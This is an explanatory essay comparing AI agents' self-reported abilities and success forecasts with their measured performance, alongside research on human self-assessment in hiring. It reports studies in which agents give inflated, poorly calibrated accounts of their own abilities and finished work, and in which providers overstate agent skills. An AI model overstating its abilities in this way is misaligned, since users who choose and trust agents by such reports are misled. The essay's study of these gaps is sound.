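# AI agents' self-reported abilities as evidence of what they can do

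## What an agent's self-report is, and what would make it evidence

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It reads files, runs programs and calls other software until it stops on its own or its budget runs out. Before people give an agent work such as repairing code or reviewing contracts, they usually have some statement about whether it can do the job. The agent may have made that statement in reply to a question, or its provider (the company or person who runs the agent) may have published it. Both are self-reports, meaning statements by an agent, or published in its name, about how well it can do something. Psychologists have studied the same kind of statement from students, employees and athletes for decades.

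Suppose a user's login service starts returning errors, and two coding agents are available at about the same price. The user describes the fault and asks each agent whether it can fix the problem. Both say yes, but one says it is 90% sure and the other 70%. The user has to pick one, and so far has only these answers to base the choice on.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a scene much like this one. An engineer asks for the chance that an agent will fix an authentication error, and a first agent answers 72% before any code exists. A second agent, watching the work, estimates 78%. A third reviews the finished patch and estimates 92%, and a fourth, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%. The patch fails. One failure after a 92% estimate proves little, since accurate estimates of 92% would still be followed by failure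 eight times in a hundred. How much weight such estimates deserve, if any, depends on how accurate they are across many tasks and agents, and on how they are produced.

### Four kinds of self-report

The loosest kind of self-report is a broad claim of skill, such as "I am an expert Python developer". In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) collected such claims by giving ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire designed for people, with ten statements such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort". Total scores range from 10 to 40. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18 and Grok 4 scored 31, yet both answered every mathematics and common-sense question in the study correctly. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, scored 10 when no task came before the questionnaire and 30 when three mathematics questions did, though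 its abilities cannot have changed between the two sessions. Jackson and colleagues treat such answers as text shaped by prompts and training. That seems right, and it means that a broad claim reflects the model's training and any instructions the provider has given it.

An agent's self-report can depend heavily on its instructions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models, all now old, to answer as an expert, as a layman, or as a person of a given race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted with the persona in stereotyped ways, but their accuracy stayed the same.

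A forecast before the task is a narrower claim, giving the probability that the agent will succeed at one stated job, like the 90% and the 70% above. The model bases it on the task description and anything else it may look at, though its training and instructions still affect how high its numbers tend to be. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for such a probability on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. They had to switch off the hidden reasoning that many models carry out before replying, because a model could otherwise have solved the task first and then reported on its finished solution. A user who asks an ordinary agent for a forecast will often not know whether it solved the task before answering.

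A judgment after the task is about finished but unchecked work. If it is given as a probability, it is also a forecast, but about work already done instead of work to come. The model has more to look at than it did before the task, and the wording of the request matters a good deal. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to find bugs, instead of asking whether a patch was correct, the average estimate fell by 13 to 15 percentage points for each of the three models they tested. These were self-reports only in a loose sense, because the reviewer ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch but was a separate agent with its own instructions. A model can also judge its work on measures other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models also rate their finished answers for effort and ability, and for most models one of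 those ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did.

The last kind is a skill published in a directory. Directories of agents typically hold a machine-readable file for each agent, called an agent card, in which the provider declares what the agent can do. The model may have had no part in writing it. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that such an entry describes how to request a skill but not how often the request succeeds. In Mittal's example, a planning agent needs the indemnification clauses of a contract summarised. It finds another agent that lists exactly this skill, and gets back fluent legal prose that is wrong about who indemnifies whom. The provider can also replace the model behind an entry without changing the entry, so a claim that was true when published may later be false.

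### When a self-report counts as evidence

An agent's report that it can do a task is evidence to the extent that the agent is more likely to make that report when it can do the task than when it cannot. If the agent would answer yes in either case, the user learns nothing about its ability from a yes, even a correct one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 coding agents can fix faults like the one in the login service and 100 cannot. When asked whether they can, 98 of the capable agents and 95 of the others say yes. A user who picks an agent that said yes has a 51% chance of getting a capable one, up from 50% before asking. If only 30 of the incapable agents had said yes, the chance would have been 77%. In the first case, a "no" is more informative than a "yes" because only two of the seven agents that said no are capable, which lowers the chance to 29%. Refusals are therefore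 worth attention when nearly every agent agrees to nearly everything.

The value of a high estimate as evidence depends on how often it accompanies failure and how often it accompanies success, but people tend to quote only one of these rates. Kaddour and colleagues report that, across all their models and methods, 62% of the estimates for tasks that ended in failure were 70% or higher. This shows that a high estimate offers little protection against failure. It would still carry some information, though, if successes nearly always drew estimates of 70% or higher.

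This definition doesn't require the model to introspect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also treat the ratings as signals that may or may not predict failure, and leave open whether any self-monitoring produces them. Someone choosing an agent can therefore test whether the ratings predict results without having to answer the harder question of whether the model can introspect.

### Five terms

The criterion is the independently measured performance that a self-report should predict. For the login fault, it could be whether the repaired service passes tests the agent has never seen. The agent's announcement that the repair worked doesn't count, because it is another self-report. A criterion also has to be hard enough that some candidates fail it. All ten of Jackson and colleagues' models scored 100% on two of the three kinds of task, so no self-report could predict which models would do better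 on those tasks.

A work sample is a test in which the candidate does a representative piece of the job and someone scores the result. The user could give both agents five old faults from the same service, ones whose correct repair is known.

Validity is how well a measure predicts the criterion. If twenty agents rate their own coding skill and then try to fix the same bugs, the ratings have high validity when agents with higher ratings fix more bugs, and none when the ratings are unrelated to the number fixed. Researchers usually express validity as a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1.

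Discrimination is how well an agent's forecasts separate the tasks it succeeds at from the tasks it fails. An agent discriminates perfectly if it forecasts an 80% chance of success for every fault it goes on to fix and a 60% chance for every fault it does not.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates. If an agent gives itself an 80% chance of fixing each of ten faults, it should fix about eight. If it fixes only three, it is overconfident.

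Current models often discriminate well but are badly calibrated. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models steer a simulated figure through 100 indoor tasks, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. Before each task, the model listed which requirements it would meet and gave a probability that the list was exactly right. When a list that proved right was paired at random with one that proved wrong, the right one had the higher probability 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models were generally overconfident at every stage. Yang and colleagues then used some of the tasks to fit a simple correction that rescales the probabilities without changing their order. On the remaining tasks, it brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy for all eight models. Someone with a record of an agent's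 forecasts and results can therefore repair its calibration, but this kind of rescaling can't add discrimination the agent lacks, because it leaves the forecasts in the same order.

Poor calibration costs money if it isn't corrected. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models could accept or decline contracts that paid a dollar for success and lost them a dollar for failure. Each model could do about half the jobs on offer. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their own forecasts of success, but still poor because those forecasts were too high.

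### Comparing candidates and comparing tasks

Research on human self-assessment and research on AI self-assessment mostly answer different questions, and it is easy to apply a result from one to the other by mistake.

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) pooled 22 earlier reviews, all of which correlate people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure such as test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. These correlations show whether people who rate themselves higher perform better but, as Zell and Krizan note, they cannot show whether people overrate themselves, or by how much. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) points out that if everyone overestimated their intelligence to a similar degree, the more intelligent would still give the higher estimates.

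Most AI studies compare one model's forecasts across many tasks and check whether they were lower on the tasks it failed. A few also compare models. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) examines overestimation across six models and, separately, within one model across 37 programming languages, and treats these as two versions of the effect.

Self-reports can be good evidence of which agent is more capable but not of which tasks an agent will fail, or the reverse. If three agents forecast a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of success on every task, and succeed on 60%, 40% and 20% of tasks respectively, their forecasts rank them correctly but can't show which tasks each will fail. In the reverse case, one agent forecasts 95% on tasks it will complete and 85% on tasks it will not, and completes one in five. A second agent forecasts 60% and 40%, and completes most of its tasks.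 Each agent's forecasts perfectly separate its successes from its failures, but a user who picks the agent with the higher forecasts will always get the worse one.

The data of Kaddour and colleagues come close to this second case. They gave agents built on three models 100 demanding programming tasks. Each average forecast below is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence. The last column is the chance that a solved task got a higher forecast than an unsolved one.

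| Model | Average forecast before the task | Tasks solved | Solved task ranked above unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 53% |

Gemini solved the fewest tasks, but its overconfidence of 77 points gave it the highest forecasts. The forecasts ranked the other two models correctly because their overconfidence was nearly equal, at 35 and 37 points, and so cancelled out in the comparison. Hofer and colleagues give the same explanation for people. Three models on 100 tasks cannot establish a general rule, and newer models have replaced all three. But the results show that a user who picked the model with the highest forecast could have done worse than by picking at random.

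In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) found a similar reversal on a very different task, matching three short handwritten answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average stated confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing, with a confidence of 88%. Across all six models, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy works out at about −0.5, but with so few models and only three texts, the size of that figure means very little. Lee's more useful observation is that stated confidence was a much better guide to which model was answering than to whether its answer was right.

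Good discrimination within each agent does not much help the user with the broken login service, who has one task and two agents, because the 90% and the 70% come from different agents and may be on different scales. The two numbers are comparable only if both agents are well calibrated, or at least miscalibrated to the same degree, and the user cannot tell that from the numbers alone. Someone who has already settled on one agent and wants to know which faults to hand over needs only discrimination, plus enough past results to choose a cutoff.

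In experiments like these, nobody gains from a high forecast. But a provider who lists a skill in a directory gets work by listing it, and Mittal argues that an open network gives every provider a reason to overstate what its agent can do. A self-report that is informative when nobody gains from it may not stay informative when someone does, even for the same model on the same tasks, because a provider can rewrite the model's instructions. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, changing the persona was enough to change the confidence without changing the accuracy.

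## How well people's self-assessments predict their performance

People who rate their own ability highly tend to perform only a little better than people who rate it lower. Psychologists know far more about human self-assessment than anyone knows about self-reports from AI agents. A small part of their evidence comes from employers asking job applicants how good they were, which is similar to the choice between two coding agents.

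### A modest relationship in almost every field

Zell and Krizan made the broadest estimate. They pooled 22 meta-analyses, each of which combined the results of many studies into one average. The meta-analyses had about 357,000 participants in all, although some samples appear in more than one of them. The correlation between self-assessment and performance averaged .29, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of .11. It was between .09 and .39 in 21 of the meta-analyses and .63 in the other, which covered language skills.

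A correlation of .29, which psychologists conventionally call moderate, is little help in choosing between two people. If self-ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the person with the higher self-rating will be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of .63, this rises to 72%. With a correlation of .09, the average for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, it falls to 53%.

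Zell and Krizan attribute these two extremes largely to feedback. Language learners get constant, clear feedback on their mistakes, while people who suspect a lie seldom learn whether they were right. This explanation is plausible, but other differences between the two fields could also account for the gap. Each extreme also comes from a single meta-analysis. For vocational skills, the field closest to hiring, six meta-analyses averaged .26 and ranged from .19 to .36.

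The average correlation also depends on how results are weighted. In Mabe and West's 1982 review, one of the 22, it was also .29, based on 267 correlations from 55 studies. Those correlations had a standard deviation of .25, so a single study could easily find no relationship or a strong one. George (1988), in *An Evaluation of Self-Assessment for Personnel Selection in New Zealand*, gives the same review's weighted average as only .19. Weighting Zell and Krizan's 22 reviews by number of participants raises their average from .29 to about .32, mostly because of one very large review of academic ability.

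### Which questions people answer best

Some of the 22 meta-analyses reported separate results for different kinds of question or task, and Zell and Krizan averaged these too.

| More accurate | r | Less accurate | r | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question | .28 | General question | .18 | 7 |
| Rating after the task | .29 | Rating before the task | .27 | 4 |
| Familiar task | .32 | Unfamiliar task | .26 | 2 |
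| Simple task | .32 | Complex task | .20 | 2 |
| Objective scoring | .30 | Subjective scoring | .22 | 4 for each |

Zell and Krizan did not test whether any of the differences in these comparisons could be due to chance, and two of the rows are based on only two meta-analyses.

The differences by task complexity and scoring method look fragile. The two meta-analyses gave correlations of .10 and .53 for simple tasks, and .15 and .24 for complex ones, so in one of them people must have judged themselves more accurately on complex tasks. The advantage of objective scoring depends on the language review, which gave a correlation of .63. Without it, the other three meta-analyses that used objective scores average about .19, slightly below the .22 for subjective scoring.

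The difference between specific and general questions is better supported, because seven meta-analyses contributed to both averages. It is also to be expected, because general questions let people define the ability themselves, and they tend to choose a definition that flatters them. A basketball player who rates her athletic ability can decide what counts as athletic, whereas if she estimates how many free throws she will make, she has only one thing to estimate. Even so, the average for specific questions was only .28.

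Doing the task first made almost no difference, which is surprising because people who have just taken a test should know more about how it went. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinion of themselves affects how they experience the test. Someone with a low opinion of their ability finds the same test harder than someone with a high opinion, even when both get the same score.

Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, tested whether the wording of a self-assessment question affects how well the answers match test scores. They gathered 154 correlations from 41 studies in which people estimated their own cognitive ability and took a standard test of it, in either order. The average correlation was .33. When people rated their general ability on a plain scale, such as low to high, Freund and Kasten's model put the correlation at .26. Compared with that, the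 correlation was .09 higher when people were asked to compare themselves with others, and .14 higher (about .40) when the question named the comparison group, such as other pupils at the same school. But a joint test of the four kinds of scale they compared narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

People also estimated their ability with numbers more accurately than their general ability, by .16. Freund and Kasten suspect this is because pupils soon learn whether their answers in school mathematics are right. Like the language result, this fits the idea that people know their abilities best where they have had clear feedback.

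A correlation of .33 between self-estimates and ability, even across thousands of people, is almost no help in judging any one of them. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so guessing 100 for a person about whom nothing else is known gives a typical error of 15 points. According to Freund and Kasten, knowing the person's self-estimate reduces that error only to 14.2 points, while a good intelligence test has a typical error of about 4.7.

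Mabe and West listed nine conditions that favour accurate self-assessment. Among them are that people compare themselves with others, rate the same ability that the test measures, rate past performance instead of predicting future achievement, remain anonymous, and expect someone to check their answers. An employer can arrange most of these, though not anonymity. In *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device*, employees rated their own work under Mabe and West's favourable conditions. They did not overrate themselves, and their ratings largely agreed with their supervisors'. Halo error, the tendency to let one overall impression influence the rating of every item, makes that agreement harder to interpret.

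### Self-assessment at work and in hiring

Most research on self-assessment at work compares employees' ratings of their own performance with their supervisors' ratings. In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), Heidemeier and Moser pooled 115 samples from such studies, covering nearly 38,000 people, and found a correlation of .22, or .34 after statistical correction.

Even that figure may overstate how well employees can judge their own work, because they often know what their supervisor thinks of them. George describes a 1984 study in which Steel and Ovalle asked 401 branch managers of lending institutions to rate themselves. The managers' ordinary self-ratings correlated .19 with their supervisors' ratings. When the managers instead based their ratings on the feedback they had received, the correlation rose to .35. Neither kind of self-rating correlated much with the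 branches' financial performance (.08 and .10).

Few researchers have tried self-assessment as a way to choose between applicants. George reviewed 46 reports on self-assessment in work and related settings, most of them with no job at stake, and found correlations from −.07 to .81, with a weighted average of .18. Two earlier reviews of selection methods found weaker correlations. Reilly and Chao's 1982 review yields an average of .15 from three correlations, and Hunter and Hunter's 1984 review gives an average of zero from four. Neither average is precise because each is based on so few studies.

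One of the highest correlations between job applicants' self-ratings and their test scores was for typing. In a 1977 study by Levine, Flory and Ash, 569 applicants for clerical jobs rated their typing speed, and their ratings correlated .64 with a typing test. But Anderson, Warner and Spencer found a correlation of only .27 among 66 clerical applicants. In a 1980 study, Ash asked 156 high-school students who were ready to start work about their typing skills. The correlation with test scores was .59 for copying plain text, .27 for letters and .07 for tables. The students had probably been timed often in class on plain text but hardly ever on tables.

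Self-ratings also predicted performance fairly well in a skilled trade. When 221 applicants for an electrician's job rated their experience with various electrical tasks, Pannone found a correlation of .42 between their ratings and their scores on a test of electrical work. The correlation was lower among applicants he had classed as fakers.

All these studies compared self-ratings with a test of the same skill, not with later job performance, which the test itself predicts imperfectly. Suppose a typing test has a correlation of .33 with job performance, which is about average for a work sample. If applicants' self-ratings correlate .64 with the test and contain no other information about job performance, their correlation with job performance will be only .64 × .33, or .21.

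In his own research, George asked 69 New Zealand organisations to include self-assessment in their hiring procedures. Fourteen did, and four produced enough data to analyse: an electronics manufacturer, a food processor, a nursing course and a government department. Applicants' self-ratings predicted their later performance poorly, and none of the personal characteristics he examined consistently made the ratings more or less predictive. George attributed much of this to the hiring situation, in which applicants have good reason to present themselves well. Four settings are too few to establish a general figure, but they are the closest human equivalent to asking several AI agents whether they can do a job and choosing one based on its answer.

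### How self-assessment compares with tests and interviews

Researchers have also measured the validity of other ways to judge job applicants. For more than twenty years, the standard summary was Schmidt and Hunter's (1998). In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that many of the 1998 figures were too high, typically by .10 to .20. The estimates below come from their second article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), which sets out the practical consequences. The last column shows how often each method would pick the better of two applicants, again assuming bell curves.

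| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Nine in ten settings exceed | Better applicant picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 | 52% |

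A structured interview asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. Among hiring methods, it has the highest average correlation with job performance, but the correlation varies widely between settings, from about .18 to .66 leaving out the top and bottom tenth. Work samples have a lower average and vary less. Sackett and colleagues suggest that some of the variation comes from how well an employer designs the procedure. They also note that the methods closest to the job tend to predict performance better than measures of general ability or personality.

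The figures are lower mainly because of a mistake in how researchers corrected for missing data. An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it used the test to hire them, the low scorers are missing, and the correlation is lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and raise the correlation to make up for it. They usually took the size of the correction from studies that had followed applicants into the job, where range restriction can be large. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had nearly always hired by other means. Few low scorers were missing from those studies, so the same correction made the correlation look much higher than it was.

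The estimate for work samples fell the most, from .54 to .33, partly because the revision used newer data. The 1998 figure comes from a 1974 review, while the revised one comes from a later meta-analysis of 54 studies. The average correlation in those studies was .26, which rose to .33 after correcting for errors in the measures of job performance.

Some researchers dispute the revision. Oh, Le and Roth argue that range restriction can matter among existing employees as well. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the employer hired a small share of applicants using something very similar to the test, which they think was rare in these studies. Cucina and Hayes (2023) object to the lower figure for cognitive ability tests and argue that it leads to several paradoxes. But a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century estimates the validity of cognitive ability tests at only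 .23.

Self-assessment correlates with performance at .29 and work samples at .33. Judged by these correlations alone, asking people how good they are seems to work nearly as well as testing them. Self-assessment looks better still when the figures are compared on the same basis, because the .33 is corrected and Zell and Krizan's .29 is almost entirely uncorrected. The uncorrected figure for work samples is .26. Where Zell and Krizan had both corrected and uncorrected figures for the same meta-analyses, correction raised the average from .27 to .35.

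The comparison fails because the two figures are for different outcomes. The work-sample figure is for overall job performance, usually as a supervisor rates it. Many of the self-assessment studies used a test score or a school grade, which is often much closer to what people had rated. Heidemeier and Moser's .22 is a fairer match because it also involves supervisors' ratings. Correcting it for errors in those ratings, with the value that Sackett and colleagues generally use, gives about .28. But the .22 comes from employees who, unlike applicants, had been doing the job and had often heard their supervisor's opinion of their work.

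In most self-assessment studies, nobody stood to gain a job from a high rating. The same is true of most work-sample studies, because nearly all of them tested existing employees, but a job incentive distorts the two measures differently. An applicant who wants the job can claim to type 90 words a minute whether or not she can, while in a typing test, wanting the job can only make her try harder. So for hiring, the better figures to compare with .33 are the zero and .15 from the two reviews of selection methods. Correcting .15 in the same way raises it to about .19, roughly the validity of an unstructured interview.

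### Overrating and the Dunning-Kruger dispute

Correlations cannot show whether people overrate themselves, so researchers have to compare the level of self-ratings with the level of performance. Across 89 Western samples, Heidemeier and Moser found that employees rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. If supervisors' ratings follow a bell curve, the average self-rating would be higher than about 63% of them. Supervisors' ratings are also opinions, so some of the gap could come from supervisors being too harsh.

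In a 1999 study, Kruger and Dunning argued that the least able people overrate themselves the most. They tested people on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar. The quarter with the lowest scores greatly overestimated how well they had done, while the top quarter slightly underestimated it. Their explanation, now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, was that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes. Someone with poor grammar, for instance, can't see which of her sentences are wrong.

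Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good at judging themselves. Suppose people guess what percentage of others they outperform. The true average is 50, but they guess 65 on average because most people overrate themselves a little. Suppose also that their guesses are only loosely related to their ability, so that a true difference of 10 points produces an average difference of 3 points in the guesses. The bottom quarter outperform 12.5% of people on average but would guess about 54%, which is 41 points too high. The top quarter outperform 87.5% but would guess about 76%, which is 11 points too low. Everyone in this example follows the same rule, yet the result is the pattern that Kruger and Dunning reported.

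Luck on the test adds to the effect. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their self-estimates look too high only because their scores are too low. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and researchers can remove it by sorting people on one test and comparing their self-estimates with their scores on a second.

Kruger and Dunning answered the point about luck in 2002. According to Freund and Kasten, the difference between low and high scorers shrinks but doesn't disappear after allowing for unreliable test scores. They consider it unsettled how much of the pattern is an artifact. Zell and Krizan are closer to Kruger and Dunning, writing that poor self-insight is most common among people who lack competence.

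The two sides disagree more about what causes the errors than about whether they exist. In the example above, the weakest quarter overrate themselves by 41 points even though they have no special difficulty judging their own work. The cause makes little difference to an employer, who hears weak applicants sound nearly as confident as strong ones either way, but it matters more to anyone who wants to fix the problem. If poor performers cannot recognise good work, teaching them the skill should improve their self-ratings. If everyone's guesses are equally imprecise, better feedback or a better question would help both strong and weak performers.

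The same arithmetic can mislead AI researchers. If a researcher sorts models by test score and finds that the weakest are the most overconfident, the models may just be similarly confident but differ in ability. The researcher would need to show that the weak models are also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### What may carry over to AI agents

Vague questions probably cause trouble for agents too. A person who rates her athletic ability can choose what to count, and an agent that calls itself an expert Python developer also leaves the task unspecified, so its claim could hold for short scripts but not for a large payment system. The human results suggest asking about the actual job, such as repairing a login service without breaking its existing tests. They also suggest naming a comparison group, though it is less clear that this would help an agent, because a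 model may have little information about the other agents a user could choose, whereas a pupil has watched her classmates work for years.

Missing feedback may matter even more. Employees usually hear about at least some of their mistakes, but an agent often never finds out whether its work was good. A patch can fail a week after the session that produced it, and the agent cannot take the failure into account in its next forecast unless someone records it and shows it to the agent. Training may provide a kind of feedback, especially on mathematics and code that a computer can check, so self-reports might be more accurate there than on tasks such as legal summaries, though only tests on the models themselves can show whether they are.

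People often overrate themselves because they want to think well of themselves, and psychologists have designed remedies for this. Zell and Krizan mention one in which people write about their most important values, which reduces their unrealistic optimism about the future. There is little reason to expect this exercise to work on an agent. A model may produce overconfident answers because its training or instructions favour confident language, without any wish to protect its self-image.

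People also draw on a lifetime of experience when they rate themselves. An applicant who says she can wire a house has usually wired one and remembers how it went. An agent may have no record of earlier jobs, and its provider can replace the underlying model overnight. The figure of .29 comes from people with long memories of their own successes and failures, so it cannot be used to estimate the validity of an agent's self-report.

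## How to ask an agent what it can do

An agent asked "Are you good at databases?" will almost certainly answer yes. Another agent would answer yes too, and no later result could prove either of them wrong. Suppose the job behind the question is a monthly sales report that has become too slow. The user could ask this instead:

> The attached query takes nine minutes to produce our monthly sales report from a PostgreSQL database of 40 million orders. You will have one attempt of at most an hour to make it finish in under 30 seconds. You may rewrite the query and add indexes on a test copy of the database, but you may not change the data. You succeed if the new query finishes in under 30 seconds in all three of three runs and returns exactly the same rows as the old one. I will run both checks myself. Do not start work yet. What is the probability that you will succeed, from 0% to 100% in steps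 of 5? What is the most likely cause of failure?

This version names the task, defines success, comes before the work, includes a question about what might go wrong and sets a scale. The wording doesn't show how many separate conversations to ask it in, so the user also has to decide that.

### Naming the task

People judge themselves somewhat more accurately on specific questions than on general ones, and there is some evidence that AI models do too. The evidence on models comes from research on their dispositions, such as how cautiously they act or how much they write, rather than their abilities.

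*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that models' answers to general questions about themselves poorly predicted how they behaved. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits common in AI models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Across the models, self-descriptions and human ratings had an average correlation of only .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

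Disagreement among the raters can't explain such a low figure, because their ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 or more. Raters were most reliable on how guarded a model was, but the correlation for that trait was slightly negative (−.14). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than the average model, while raters found it far more guarded than average. The only sizeable correlation was for verbosity (.40), and even that could be due to chance. Contreras also asked about the same habits in two formats, direct statements and short scenarios, and the models' rankings in one format were unrelated to their rankings in the other.

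*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well broad and narrow questions predict the behavior of 11 models on four tasks: a card game with risky choices, a test of whether the model gives in to a wrong majority, a test of honesty about its own confidence, and a test of implicit bias. Beforehand, the models answered either broad questions about personality, such as whether they see themselves as cautious, or narrow questions about the coming task, such as whether they intend to flip cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the narrow questions correlated .22 with behavior in the card game, .47 with giving in to the majority and .67 with honesty. The best broad questions reached only .07.

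These correlations compare each model with itself under 54 variations of its settings and questionnaire. They show whether a model's behavior changes with its answers, but a user could not use them to tell which of two models is more careful. In the bias test, the more firmly a model stated its intention to sort people without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was (−.59). Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A user who trusted the answers, however, would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

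Neither study asked a model whether it could do a job, so the case for asking narrow questions about ability rests partly on analogy. A more basic reason to ask them is that a user can check the answers, such as a forecast about one sales report. Without checks, nobody can find out whether an agent's answers predict anything.

### Stating what counts as success

An agent may judge its work accurately by one standard while the user judges it by another. For example, a query that runs in ten seconds but drops every order without a customer number succeeds if only speed matters. The question above rules out counting that query as a success because it requires the rows to match exactly. It also specifies who will run the checks.

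The question should also state the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in three, if the attempts are independent. Two equally able agents could therefore give forecasts of 50% and 88% because they made different assumptions about retries. Different assumptions about time limits, permitted tools and human help can also change forecasts. Someone comparing agents should specify all of these conditions in the question and then hold every agent to them.

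### Choosing the moment

A user can ask for a forecast of success before, during or after the work. Kaddour and colleagues compared all three on 100 programming tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. They used tests to determine whether each attempt had succeeded. The forecasts came from separate agents built on the same models as the agents doing the tasks.

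The forecasting agents had different information at each stage. Before the work, they had the task description and could read the project's code, but could not change or run it. During the work, they saw the record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, they saw the finished patch and could explore the project with the patch applied. Some reviewers at this last stage had instructions to look for bugs.

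| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | Same, told to find bugs | Solved ranked above unsolved: before | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

For every model, the average forecast made after the work was more than double the success rate. The last three columns show discrimination, where guessing would score 50%. By that measure, forecasts made before the work were slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewers had more information.

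The difference is too small to rely on. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 75% before the work and from 46% to 70% after it. For Claude, the intervals are 49% to 78% and 42% to 67%. Each model's two intervals overlap heavily, and all four include 50%, so neither kind of forecast was clearly better than guessing. All three models did a little better beforehand, which is suggestive, but their results aren't independent because they attempted the same 100 tasks.

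Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. In their example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the forecasting agent put the chance of success at 45%. It wrote that the biggest risk was getting the exact name of the setting in Chromium, the underlying browser code, wrong without a reference to check. The reviewing agent then saw a patch that added the new option, limited it to the right version of the software and seemed logically sound. It put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

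The reviewer's quoted reasons all concern how the parts of the patch fit together, and they don't include the earlier doubt about the name. Whether or not the name broke the patch, the first answer was more useful to a user than the second, because it identified something a person could have looked up in a few minutes and given to the agent. That is why the database question includes a request for the most likely cause of failure, though nobody in this study tested whether asking for a cause makes the number itself more accurate.

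The qutebrowser case differs from the averages. GPT's average forecast rose only from 70% before the work to 73% after it, while Claude's fell from 64% to 61% and Gemini's from 99% to 77%. A finished patch may distract the reviewer, but it doesn't reliably make the reviewer more optimistic.

Forecasts made during the work were of little use for two of the three models. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. It fell slightly further on tasks that Claude went on to solve than on those it failed. GPT's forecasts also fell, and they didn't distinguish the tasks it solved from those it failed. Gemini's forecasts improved from no better than guessing at the first check to 64% at the second and third.

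Results differ for other kinds of work. In Yang and colleagues' household simulation with newer models, all eight models' judgments after the task were more accurate than their forecasts before it, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller. Confidence after the task was better than confidence before it at separating right judgments from wrong ones for five models, and worse for three.

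When you ask matters most in web research. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had agents built on five models search for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. At the end, a correct run had higher confidence than a wrong one 85% of the time on average. That figure was at most 60% halfway through and still below 70% when the run was nine tenths complete.

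The agents kept switching from one line of search to another, so their early confidence applied to a line they later abandoned. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it changed its search terms, then reached 95% once it had found the man and confirmed the details. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence and restarting the run if it is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway.

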